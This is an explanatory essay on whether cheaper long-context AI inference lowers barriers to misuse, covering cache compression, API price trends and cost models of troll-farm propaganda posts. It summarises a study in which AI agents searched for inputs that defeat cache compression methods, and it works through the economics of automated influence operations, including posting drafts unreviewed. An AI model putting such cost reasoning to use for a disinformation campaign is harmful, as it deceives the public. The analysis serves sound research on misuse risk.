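# Does Cheaper Long-Context AI Make Large-Scale Misuse Easier?

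## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and running them costs money for chips and electricity. The cost rises when a model has to process a long document or conversation, and researchers have published many methods for reducing it. Some now include a warning about misuse. In April, Kim and Gwon (2026) wrote in *CASK*, a paper on reducing the memory that long jobs use, that cheaper long-context inference can "modestly reduce the barrier" to scaling up systems that produce misleading or manipulative content. Whether they are right depends mostly on what people who misuse these models spend their money on and what stops them from doing more.

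Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. The model works in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. Each new token depends on the context, which consists of the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and what the model has already written of its answer. A model's context window is the most context it can take.

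The model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for every new token. For each token, at every layer of the network, it keeps two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give to this one, and a value, which holds the information they draw from it. Together, the keys and values make up the KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so a context of 100,000 tokens needs a cache a hundred times as large as a context of 1,000. Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues point out in *Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) that on long inputs the cache can dominate both the memory a model needs and the cost of writing each token. KV cache compression methods discard, merge or shrink parts of the cache. Kim and Gwon's method keeps the entries that a chain of reasoning depends on and merges the repetitive ones.

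Kim and Gwon discuss misuse in one sentence. It follows a separate concern, that compression errors can silently alter a model's reasoning, and comes before mitigations they call "limited but concrete". They release no new base model or dataset, spell out the limits of their claims, and publish tests that show where the compressed model departs from the full one. These steps help users who might trust the method too much, but do little to stop a propagandist. Kim and Gwon tested CASK on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it, and released their own code under a permissive licence. Someone who wanted the savings for a bad purpose would hardly need a new base model.

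### The impact statements of 2026

Other teams working on efficiency have written similar paragraphs, though the harms they name vary. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026), which also compresses the cache, lists harmful automation, surveillance over long records, and systems that process sensitive documents. *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) speeds up generation by having a model's last few layers draft several tokens, which the full model then checks together. It lists spam, phishing messages, disinformation and fake reviews, and, where the model writes persuasive or personalised text, surveillance, impersonation and automated social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access). Few of the harms *SEED* lists need a long context. Lin and colleagues trained their models on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and their concern is cheap generation of any length.

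Gelberg and colleagues, who train models so that their caches compress better, make the most limited claim. They write that lower costs could amplify both beneficial and harmful uses, but that their method creates no "misuse vectors" beyond those of the underlying models. O'Neill and colleagues likewise note that the base model gains no new generative capabilities from Still.

A method can add "no new misuse routes" and still change what people do with a model by making its existing abilities cheaper to use. A model that can summarise one person's messages can summarise a million people's, and cost may decide whether anybody does it. So Gelberg and colleagues do not contradict Kim and Gwon. Both place the risk in scale, and the claim about cost does not depend on new misuse routes.

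Several less prominent papers follow the same pattern. *DropKV* (2026) lists both high-volume disinformation and automated surveillance of private communications. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026), on compressing long documents before the model uses them, mentions large-scale analysis of sensitive text. *Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026) applies the argument to video, where the harms are impersonation and misleading synthetic footage. But not all researchers working on nearly identical methods agree. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) identifies no broader impacts that need discussion. The ethics statement in *SeKV* (2026), a method that halves peak memory use on long inputs, covers inherited risks and the side effects of compression, and treats the hardware saving as an environmental benefit.

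Authors who propose safeguards mostly leave them to whoever runs the model. O'Neill and colleagues want deployments to inherit the base model's safety, privacy and access controls, while Gelberg and colleagues point to monitoring, access control and usage policies. Both teams experimented on open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model at home has no provider to monitor them and can ignore the usage policy.

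### The form behind the statements

These statements resemble one another partly because NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist of sixteen questions on matters such as reproducibility, computing resources and licences. The tenth is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a justification. The guidance's examples of malicious use include disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance. *DropKV* lists two harms, disinformation and surveillance.

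Under the guidance, authors should flag a direct path to a harmful application, but it is "not needed to point out that a generic algorithm" for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. (*Fast KVzip* (2026), another cache-compression paper, reproduces this text along with the rest of the form.) Cache compression looks much like a generic algorithm in this sense, so authors can claim to have followed the instructions whether or not they write about disinformation.

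Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, present a method that makes reasoning models cheaper to run by shortening their output. They gave the oddest answer to the question about impacts. They answered "No", but then named a "notable omission", the risk that cheaper reasoning models lower the barrier to generating deceptive content. They also encouraged "authors" to add a section about this risk, so the entry reads as though a reviewer had written it.

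None of these papers tests the warning. Kim and Gwon measured how often a compressed model picks the same next token as the full one. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy and tokens per second. Gelberg and colleagues measured, among other things, how well a model answers questions about a text after its cache has been compressed. No experiment includes an operator with a budget or an audience, and none of the papers quantifies "modestly". The statements are still some evidence, because they come from people who understand the costs of inference, many of whom thought the risk worth a sentence. But people will list risks when a form prompts for them, so ten similar sentences written to the same prompt are much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. Lin and colleagues come closest to treating the question as open, asking future work on efficient inference to evaluate whether acceleration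 changes the scale or detectability of misuse.

### An older argument about hired writers

The argument predates cache compression. In 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, included cheaper and more effective disinformation among the harms to expect. It noted that some researchers predicted it would stay cheaper to hire people to write disinformation, but Weidinger's group thought it just as possible that models would become cheaper. The disagreement was reasonable at the time because models wrote unevenly and somebody had to read and repair the drafts, so using a model saved money only if that work cost less than hiring someone to write the posts.

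In 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published a fuller treatment, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*. It drew on more than a year of work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, including a workshop with 30 disinformation researchers, machine-learning experts and policy analysts. The paper examined influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions. The researchers expected language models to make these operations cheaper to run, which would bring them within reach of new actors and give an edge to propagandists-for-hire who automated their writing. They also expected previously expensive tactics, such as personalised content, to become cheaper. Overall, they judged that models would be useful to propagandists and would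 likely transform online influence operations.

Goldstein and colleagues also list four things an operation needs: a model must exist, the propagandist must have reliable access to it, the content must be distributed, and somebody must be affected by it. They used these stages to sort possible countermeasures, but the same stages help locate the effect of a price cut. Cheaper inference makes access easier, but the propagandist still has to distribute the content and change readers' minds.

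The argument in the 2026 impact statements is weaker than this older one because there is less money left to save. Weidinger and Goldstein were comparing a model with a human writer, and saving the writer's wages could plausibly transform an operation's budget if the model can replace them. Kim and Gwon are comparing a cheap model with a somewhat cheaper one, so even a large percentage saving can come to very little money.

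### Four steps, each of which can fail

Written out in full, the claim runs as follows:

1. A given job of inference gets cheaper.
2. People who misuse models pay less as a result.
3. They produce more, or people start who would otherwise have stayed out.
4. More harm follows.

If compressing a cache saves memory but loses details, the price per token falls, but the price per usable output may not. A company that sells access to a model may keep the savings instead of lowering its prices, and misusers who run short jobs have little cache to compress. People who do pay less may keep the money instead of generating more. Extra posts may reach nobody, or may replace posts that people used to write by hand, leaving the total unchanged.

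For people who are already operating, the steps multiply. As an approximation for small changes:

*rise in harm ≈ fall in inference cost × share of the fall that reaches misusers × response of output to price × response of harm to output*

In an example with invented numbers, inference costs fall by 20 percent and half of that reaches misusers, so their prices fall by 10 percent. They produce 0.3 percent more for each 1 percent drop in price, so their output rises by 3 percent. If harm rises half as fast as output, it rises by 1.5 percent, which would fit the word "modestly" well enough. If any one of these factors is close to zero, the increase in harm is too.

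Newcomers do not fit this formula. A small price cut has a disproportionate effect when it lets someone start an operation they previously could not afford. A defender of the claim could therefore accept that cheaper inference would barely affect established operations and still worry about the new ones it would make possible.

### What "barrier" can mean

How strong that reply is depends on the kind of barrier. One possible barrier is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, such as a post or a conversation. It matters most to people who already work at high volume, and this is the sense of "barrier" that fits Kim and Gwon's talk of "scaling".

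Start-up cost is the money somebody must spend before producing the first unit. Compression can lower it for people who run models on their own machines, because a smaller cache fits on a cheaper chip. *SeKV* offers this kind of saving by halving memory use. Kim and Gwon did their local debugging on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, although their main results came from data-centre hardware. Somebody who rents a model and pays by the token has no chip to buy, so compression can remove almost no start-up cost of this kind.

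Goldstein and colleagues expected models to help propagandists who lack the linguistic or cultural knowledge to write for their target audience. That help comes from the quality of the model, so a lower price adds to it only when it puts a better model within someone's budget. Anyone who argues that cheaper memory will bring in unskilled newcomers has to show that it gives them access to a better model, and the impact statements do not.

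Even a real fall in one of these costs may change nothing if something else is the limit. O'Neill and colleagues call the KV cache "the binding constraint" on what long-running AI systems can do. In economics and optimisation, a binding constraint is the limit that actually holds an activity back, so easing any other limit changes little. For example, an operation that can afford to write 10,000 posts a day but has only enough accounts to publish 500 would publish no more if the cost of writing halved. If it could afford to write only 400, the same price cut would let it publish 500, the most its accounts allow.

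The cache may well be the main obstacle for an engineer building a coding agent that works for days on end, but irrelevant to a propagandist posting short comments under news stories. Sceptics of the claim say that misusers run out of accounts, distribution and audience attention long before they run out of money for inference. The warning in *CASK* holds only if at least some misusers run out of money for inference first.

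## How is long-context inference getting cheaper, and by how much?

Before a model writes anything, it reads the prompt, many tokens at once, and fills the KV cache as it goes. Reading and writing both take more computation as the context grows because of attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every token before it and draws information from the ones that match. Writing a token after 100,000 others takes a hundred times as many comparisons as writing one after 1,000. The computation for reading grows faster because every token in the prompt must be compared with the tokens before it, so a prompt a hundred times as long takes about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

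Memory speed also limits writing. The chip must reread the growing cache for every new token, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*. Providers keep costs down by serving many users on one chip at the same time. The chip can read the model's parameters once for all of them, but each user has a separate cache. Large caches therefore limit how many users fit, or force the provider to move data to slower memory, as Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Adversarial Loops*.

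The size of the cache is easy to work out:

*bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. Key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and store each number in 2 bytes. That comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. For this model, a context of 131,072 tokens (usually sold as "128K") needs about 43 GB.

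Suppose a server has 400 GB of memory free after loading this model. It can hold 9 conversations of that length, or 37 if a compression method shrinks each cache to a quarter of its size. The server still reads about 400 GB of cache at each step, so a step takes about as long as before but produces four times as many tokens, and the cost of writing each token falls by almost three-quarters. This best case assumes that compression adds no overhead, that enough users are waiting to fill the extra places, and that the chip can do the additional arithmetic without slowing down. If compression starts only after the model has read the prompt, the cost of reading the prompt stays the same.

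Short jobs gain much less. A 1,000-token conversation needs 0.33 GB of memory, so the same server could already hold about 1,200 of them and would probably run out of computing power first.

### Discarding and merging

CASK, the method whose impact statement warns about misuse, combines merging with eviction, which means discarding the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. It evicts entries from the prompt first, because a prompt that fills the memory budget leaves no room for the model's own reasoning. As the model then writes, CASK leaves the core of the reasoning alone and folds each group of repetitive entries, such as restatements and second checks of the same step, into a weighted average:

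*merged key = Σ aᵢkᵢ ÷ Σ aᵢ*

Here *kᵢ* are the keys in the group and *aᵢ* are their importance weights. CASK averages the values in the same way.

To measure the effect of compression, Kim and Gwon took text the model had written with a full cache, fed it token by token to the same model with a compressed cache, and checked how often the model's first choice matched the next token in the text. On six problems from each of two years of an American mathematics competition, the match rate was 87 to 92 percent, with 37 to 65 percent of the cache gone by the end. TriAttention, a competing method that only evicts cache entries, reached 86 to 90 percent. Some of the mismatches may be unrelated to compression, because on the 2024 problems the first one came at about the ninth token on average, for both methods and at every cache budget, when there was probably little or nothing to discard yet.

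Agreement was much lower on tasks with long prompts, averaging about 64 percent. In four of the five document tasks that Kim and Gwon compared in detail, the merging step never ran, so all the savings came from cutting the prompt. The effect on finished answers varied widely. The compressed model produced the same text as the full model on one question-answering task with 98 percent of the cache removed, but on a news-summary task with 84 percent removed, its wording overlapped with the full model's by only 17 percent.

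A good summary can be worded in different ways, so word overlap is a poor guide to what a misuser would lose. The better measure would be the usable-output rate, the share of outputs an operator could use after at most light editing. An operator who wants plausible text on a theme may not care which of several reasonable words the model picks, but one who wants the model to find particular facts in a long record would care if compression had deleted them.

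Oj and colleagues show how badly that second kind of job can go wrong. They set AI agents to search for inputs that a model could handle with its full cache but not with a compressed one. The agents found a simple pattern that defeats Fast KVzip, which performs well on standard tests at up to fourfold compression. The context has an up-to-date ledger in the middle and an outdated one, clearly marked as stale, at the end, and the model is asked about the up-to-date one. Compression lowered accuracy on this task from 0.93 to 0.35. Finding a failure of roughly this size cost about 20 cents on average with a small model. Another method, Compactor, also did worse on an ordinary benchmark, scoring 0.75 at fourfold compression on RULER, a set of long-context tests, compared with 0.88 for the uncompressed model.

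Zhang and colleagues trace failures like these to the way eviction methods choose what to keep. A method may miss information that the model needs only later, favour tokens that attract attention but do not affect the output, or keep one half of a related pair of facts and delete the other. They also find that the damage doesn't grow steadily with compression. Keeping only 5 or 10 percent of the cache usually hurt performance, but on some tasks the model did as well as it did with the full cache, or better. An operator therefore can't predict the quality loss from the compression ratio alone and would have to test it on their own task.

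### Storing less precisely and reading less

Quantization keeps every token but stores its numbers less precisely, so the only term in the formula that changes is bytes per number. Going from 2 bytes to 1 cuts the 43 GB cache to about 21 GB, and going to half a byte (4 bits) cuts it to about 11 GB, plus a small overhead for the scaling factors needed to read the numbers back. In principle, an operator could combine 4-bit storage with fourfold eviction and shrink the cache sixteenfold, to less than 3 GB. The errors would also combine, since the model would have fewer entries and a less precise copy of each.

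Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads less of it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses it in its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. A small component called the indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, and the main attention step then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a context of 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64. But the indexer still has to score all 131,072, using 64 separate heads, each measuring a different kind of relevance. On long contexts, the scoring itself takes a lot of compute.

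*MISA* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. It divides the context into blocks of 1,024 tokens and averages the indexer's keys within each block. It uses these averages to estimate which 8 of the 64 heads matter most for the current token, and only those 8 then score every token in the context individually. At 131,072 tokens, the number of scores falls from about 8.4 million to 1.1 million, including those used to choose the heads.

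The indexer ran about 3.8 times as fast on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The speedup was smaller than the eightfold cut in indexer scores because moving data and choosing heads also take time. Quality barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.2's average on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, fell from 51.05 to 50.85, and the score of GLM-5, another open-weight model, rose slightly. Neither model needed retraining.

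However, Zhou and colleagues timed only the indexer. If scoring took 30 percent of the model's total running time (an invented figure), making it 3.8 times as fast would cut the total by 22 percent. If it took 10 percent, the cut would be 7 percent. The method also does not reduce how much of the KV cache the chip has to read at that stage. Since the model might need any token later, the whole cache has to stay in memory, so sparse attention alone does not let more users share a server the way compression does.

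### Reusing what the model has already read

Prompt caching avoids processing the same text twice. The provider keeps the KV cache for a prompt after answering it, and if the next request begins with the same text, the model starts from the stored results. The match has to begin at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. Caching doesn't reduce quality, since the stored values are the same ones the model would have recomputed. It also doesn't reduce the cost of generating the answer.

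OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, and 1.25 times the normal price to store it. Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, 50 questions about a document of 100,000 tokens. Without caching, sending the document 50 times costs 50 cents. With caching, the first reading costs 1.25 cents and the other 49 cost a tenth of a cent each, for a total of about 6 cents.

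Anthropic's discount for cached text has grown. In 2025 Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached text on all its models. In September 2026, according to eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026), a million tokens of fresh input cost $10 on both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, but a million cached tokens cost $1 on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. With Fable 5.2, in November, the fresh price fell to $8 and the cached price to $0.20. Across these three models, the fresh price fell 20 percent and the cached price 80 percent, so most of the saving on long, repetitive jobs doesn't show up in the headline price.

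### How fast have prices fallen?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of achieving a given score on six benchmarks fell at rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small open-weight model, did better on the same questions for $0.12. The steepest declines came in the last year of the data, which end in February 2025, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

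In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) estimated a slower price decline than Epoch AI did. They calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark, which includes the long chains of working that newer reasoning models write before they answer. Those extra tokens can make a model cost more per question even if its price per token is lower. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it came from so few models that the data are consistent with no decline. The researchers summarise the trend as 5- to 10-fold a year, and attribute the difference from Epoch AI's estimate to the extra tokens, the later period and their larger sample of models.

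Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the price decline came from better algorithms. They used open-weight models because anyone can host one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After dividing out cheaper hardware, they attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. KV cache compression and sparse attention can account for only part of that 3-fold decline.

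In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship models showed no clear trend. Du attributes this pattern to competition. Prices began falling faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. At the top end, companies could charge a premium for reasoning models until a rival appeared. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power more than the cost of running the model.

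The flagship result is weaker than it looks because Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model that drops below $5 leaves the group, so the group's average price has little room to fall. Even the economy trend fits the data only loosely.

Du's figures seem to conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, and they found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science questions but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Du fixes a price band and lets the models in it improve. Performance that counted as excellent last year gets cheap quickly, while the best model on sale today stays expensive. Du's rate for economy models works out at about 1.9-fold a year, close to Gundlach and colleagues'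 1.7-fold for the lowest scores.

That slow rate may be the most relevant one for anyone who mass-produces simple text, since the models that can do it were already cheap. In Epoch AI's data, a model that beat GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024. GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.20 per million in September 2026, assuming three input tokens for every output token, the ratio Epoch AI appears to use. The big companies' lowest list prices have not kept falling.

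None of these series tracks long contexts separately, and Gundlach and colleagues explicitly exclude them. Providers now sell far more context than they used to, which is indirect evidence that long-context inference has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that context windows have grown about 30-fold a year, and reports that Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it cost too much to run.

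### What long prompts cost now

Some providers charge more per token once a prompt passes a certain length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* list no separate rate for long prompts. The table shows prices in US dollars per million tokens, with any long-prompt rate in brackets.

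| Model | Date | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 (20) | 1 (2) | 50 (75) |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.75) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2 (4) | 0.20 (0.40) | 12 (18) |
| DeepSeek's cheapest rate, off-peak | 2026 | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 |

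Google also charges for the time it keeps a cache in storage. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists an input price for Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon of $2 until the end of November and $4 from 1 December, regardless of prompt length.

At these prices, reading the first Harry Potter novel (about 100,000 tokens) costs $1 with GPT-6 Astra, 80 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, about 2 cents with DeepSeek and 1 cent with GPT-6 Luna. Reading it again from the cache costs 2 cents with Fable 5.2 and a tenth of a cent with Luna. The choice of model changes the cost a hundredfold, far more than any single compression method could.

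### From a paper to a misuser's bill

How much of a technical saving reaches a misuser depends on whether they rent a model or run their own. Someone who runs an open-weight model gets the saving as soon as they install the code. For example, a home graphics card with 10 GB free for the cache can hold about 68,000 tokens for a small model with 36 layers and the same 8 heads and head dimension of 128. Fourfold compression raises that to 270,000, enough for four long conversations instead of one. But if each job is a comment of 500 tokens, including the prompt, the card can hold 135 of them at once without compression.

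Customers who rent access to a model get only the savings its provider passes on. Earlier in 2026, DeepSeek offered its V4-Flash model at $0.14 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.0028 for cached input. Its off-peak rates later rose to $0.22 and $0.007, with peak rates twice as high. Google doubled its Argon price in a day. Algorithms did not get worse in those months, so competition and demand for chips can temporarily outweigh technical progress. Over several years, though, much of the saving has reached customers.

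A single paper contributes little to that trend. The 22 percent saving in the MISA example equals less than three months of progress at the 3-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. Even a method that cut the cost of an entire job fourfold would equal only about 15 months of progress. If such a method had never been published, misusers would probably have had the same price a little later. The warning in *CASK* is more plausible as a statement about the whole field, since the field's combined output produces the 3-fold rate. Some of this work is already in commercial products such as DeepSeek-V4, which Zhou and colleagues describe as sparse attention on top of a fourfold-compressed cache.

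Cheaper tokens do not always lower the total bill, because people also use more of them. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, processes its whole context again at each step. If it adds 2,000 tokens per step for 100 steps, it ends with a context of 200,000 tokens but has processed 10.1 million tokens of input. With GPT-6 Astra, that costs $101 at full price, or about $12 if all previously processed input comes from the cache. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score has dropped.

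*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, argues that each tenfold fall in the cost of inference expands the market by more than tenfold, so total energy use rises. It compares this to James Watt's steam engine, which used coal more efficiently and ended up increasing demand for it. The paper does not measure this response, and it is describing an entire economy in which people keep finding new uses for AI. A misuser who is satisfied with last year's quality can do the same job for less money. To respond as strongly as the paper predicts, they would have to raise output by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, and they would need somewhere to put the extra text.

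## How much of a propaganda campaign's cost is inference?

Cheaper inference saves a propagandist little if inference is a small part of the campaign's cost. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates what a propagandist pays per social media post, with and without a language model. Musser knew of only one earlier public calculation, which dealt mainly with faked images and audio. His figures cover only the cost of producing content. Running a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it, so inference is a smaller share of a whole campaign's budget than of the content costs below.

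### The price of one post

If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs:

*w ÷ L*

With a language model, the writer becomes a reviewer, who prompts the model, reads its drafts and approves the good ones, perhaps after a light edit. Reviewing is *α* times as fast as writing, so the labour for each draft costs *w ÷ (α × L)*. Running the model adds an inference cost, *IC*. Only a fraction *p* of the drafts are good enough to post (the usable-output rate), so the operator pays for *1 ÷ p* drafts to get one post:

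*(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p*

If reviewing a draft is six times as fast as writing a post and half the drafts are usable, a reviewer checks two drafts on average to get one usable post, which takes a third of the time needed to write one. When inference costs almost nothing, using the model saves money whenever *α*, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, is greater than *1 ÷ p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable.

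Musser took wages and workloads from reporting on Russian troll farms, offices where paid staff pose as ordinary internet users. Job advertisements from the best known, the Internet Research Agency, imply that it paid $2.86 to $9.53 an hour (in 2022 dollars) in 2014 and 2015. In 2022, an apparently related outfit called Cyber Front Z offered an undercover reporter the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. The agency expected its Twitter staff to write five or six tweets an hour, while Cyber Front Z wanted 20 to 25 comments. Across 10,000 random draws from these ranges, a human-written post cost 44 cents on average, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91.

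To estimate the cost of inference, he assumed a 40-token post, which at 2023 prices cost $0.0024 with GPT-4 and $0.0006 with a model from the AI company Cohere. He set the top of the range at $0.024 to allow for propagandists who run their own models less efficiently than a large company would. No one had measured *α* for propaganda, so he used studies of programmers using AI code completion, which suggested a range of 2 to 10.

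### Where the savings come from

On average, the language model broke even with human writers when 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 51 percent. At 75 percent, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million of the $4.4 million it would have paid writers, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few operators work on this scale. Twitter's data on state-linked campaigns, released between late 2018 and the end of 2021, have large gaps, but only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey exceeded 10 million tweets in them. In a plainer account for Georgetown's CSET, Musser called it "all but certain" that a well-run team using existing models would save money on content.

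Almost all of that $3 million saving comes from labour. Using the averages of Musser's ranges, free inference would increase the saving by only about $160,000, or 5 percent. It would also lower the break-even rate from about 25 percent to 20 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is due to the reviewer's time. In Musser's sensitivity test, none of his estimates depended heavily on inference cost, and the break-even rate depended mostly on how much faster people can review than write.

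Suppose a human-written post costs 44 cents, reviewing a draft is six times as fast as writing one, and 75 percent of drafts are usable. The reviewer's time then costs 7.3 cents per draft. If inference costs 1 cent per draft, a usable post costs (7.3 + 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 11.1 cents. If the price of inference falls by 90 percent, to 0.1 cents per draft, a usable post costs (7.3 + 0.1) ÷ 0.75, or about 9.9 cents, which is only 11 percent less.

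A better model could easily save more than the tenfold price cut. In this example, raising the usable-output rate from 75 to 84 percent saves as much as the price cut, and raising it to 90 percent saves considerably more. Cache compression, however, can damage a model's output. If the method that made inference ten times cheaper also lowered the usable-output rate from 75 to 67 percent, the reviewer would spend so much extra time on bad drafts that the operator would save nothing.

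Propagandists may not respond to small savings anyway. Musser doubts that they all try to minimise costs, and speculates that an agency which rewards managers for the size of their staff might resist AI altogether. He also notes that faked images and video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the tools to make them existed, and became more common only once image generators were easy to use. If convenience matters that much, an 11 percent saving on content is unlikely to change many plans.

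### The same calculation at 2026 prices

The price of generating a post has fallen since 2023, but how much depends on the model. A 40-token post cost 0.24 cents with GPT-4. With Claude Fable 5.2, a top model, it costs 0.16 cents, a third less, at the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With GPT-6 Luna, it costs 0.002 cents, less than a hundredth of the GPT-4 price.

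Musser counted only the tokens in the post itself. A real request also includes instructions and usually the discussion the post replies to, and the operator pays for the model to read all of it. The table keeps the reviewer's cost at 7.3 cents per draft and the usable-output rate at 75 percent, and varies the model and the prompt length. All costs are in US cents.

| Prompt | Model | Inference per draft | Cost per usable post | Inference share |
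|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | GPT-4 (2023) | 0.24 | 10.1 | 3% |
| Not counted | GPT-6 Luna | 0.002 | 9.8 | under 0.1% |
| Not counted | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.16 | 10.0 | 2% |
| 1,000 tokens | GPT-6 Luna | 0.012 | 9.8 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.96 | 11.1 | 12% |
| 100,000 tokens, from cache | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100,000 tokens, from cache | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.2 | 12.7 | 23% |
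| 100,000 tokens, fresh | GPT-6 Luna | 1.0 | 11.1 | 12% |
| 100,000 tokens, fresh | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80 | 117 | 92% |

For short posts from a cheap model, even free inference would lower the cost by only 0.2 percent. Inference becomes a large expense only when the operator uses an expensive model, a long prompt, or both. KV cache compression could make a real difference only in the last row, where the operator gives Fable 5.2 a new novel-length document for every post and spends over 90 percent of the content budget on inference. That operator could also save most of the money by switching to Luna, if Luna's drafts were good enough.

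The table understates some costs. If Fable 5.2 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each post, that would add 2 cents per draft. Review may also take longer when a post depends on a long document, because somebody has to check the details against it. That would raise the labour cost and bring inference's share of the total back down.

Another weakness is that Musser drew pay and workload independently, so some draws combine the Internet Research Agency's better pay with Cyber Front Z's much heavier quotas, and others do the reverse. If each organization's pay is matched with its own quota, a post at the agency cost roughly 60 cents to $1.50, and a comment at Cyber Front Z only 7 to 11 cents. At 9 cents, the reviewer's time for each draft costs 1.5 cents instead of 7.3, and the tenfold price cut in the earlier example lowers the cost of a post by 36 percent instead of 11. Inference was therefore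 a larger share of costs for the cheapest troll farms in 2023 than Musser's averages suggest. At Luna's current price with a 1,000-token prompt, it would be less than 1 percent of their cost per post.

Some campaigns spend little on either wages or inference. Many of the Egyptian and Saudi posts in Twitter's data were automated quotations from the Quran, which cost almost nothing to produce. A language model would make posts like these more varied and convincing but could hardly make them cheaper.

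### Taking out the reviewer

Review accounts for most of the cost in these examples, so the effect of cheaper inference depends on how much review the operator thinks is necessary. Suppose a person reads only some of the drafts and the rest are posted unread. The table shows the total cost per usable post, using the values from the earlier example, with 75 percent of drafts usable.

| Drafts a person reads | Cost with inference at 1 cent | Cost with inference at 0.1 cents | Fall in cost |
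|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.1 cents | 9.9 cents | 11% |
| One in 10 | 2.3 cents | 1.1 cents | 52% |
| One in 100 | 1.4 cents | 0.23 cents | 84% |
| None | 1.3 cents | 0.13 cents | 90% |

The price of inference barely matters to someone who reads every draft, but any cut fully benefits someone who reads none. Dropping the reviewer saves more than the price cut does. With inference at 1 cent, it lowers the cost of a usable post from 11.1 cents to 1.3, and the tenfold price cut then saves another 1.2 cents.

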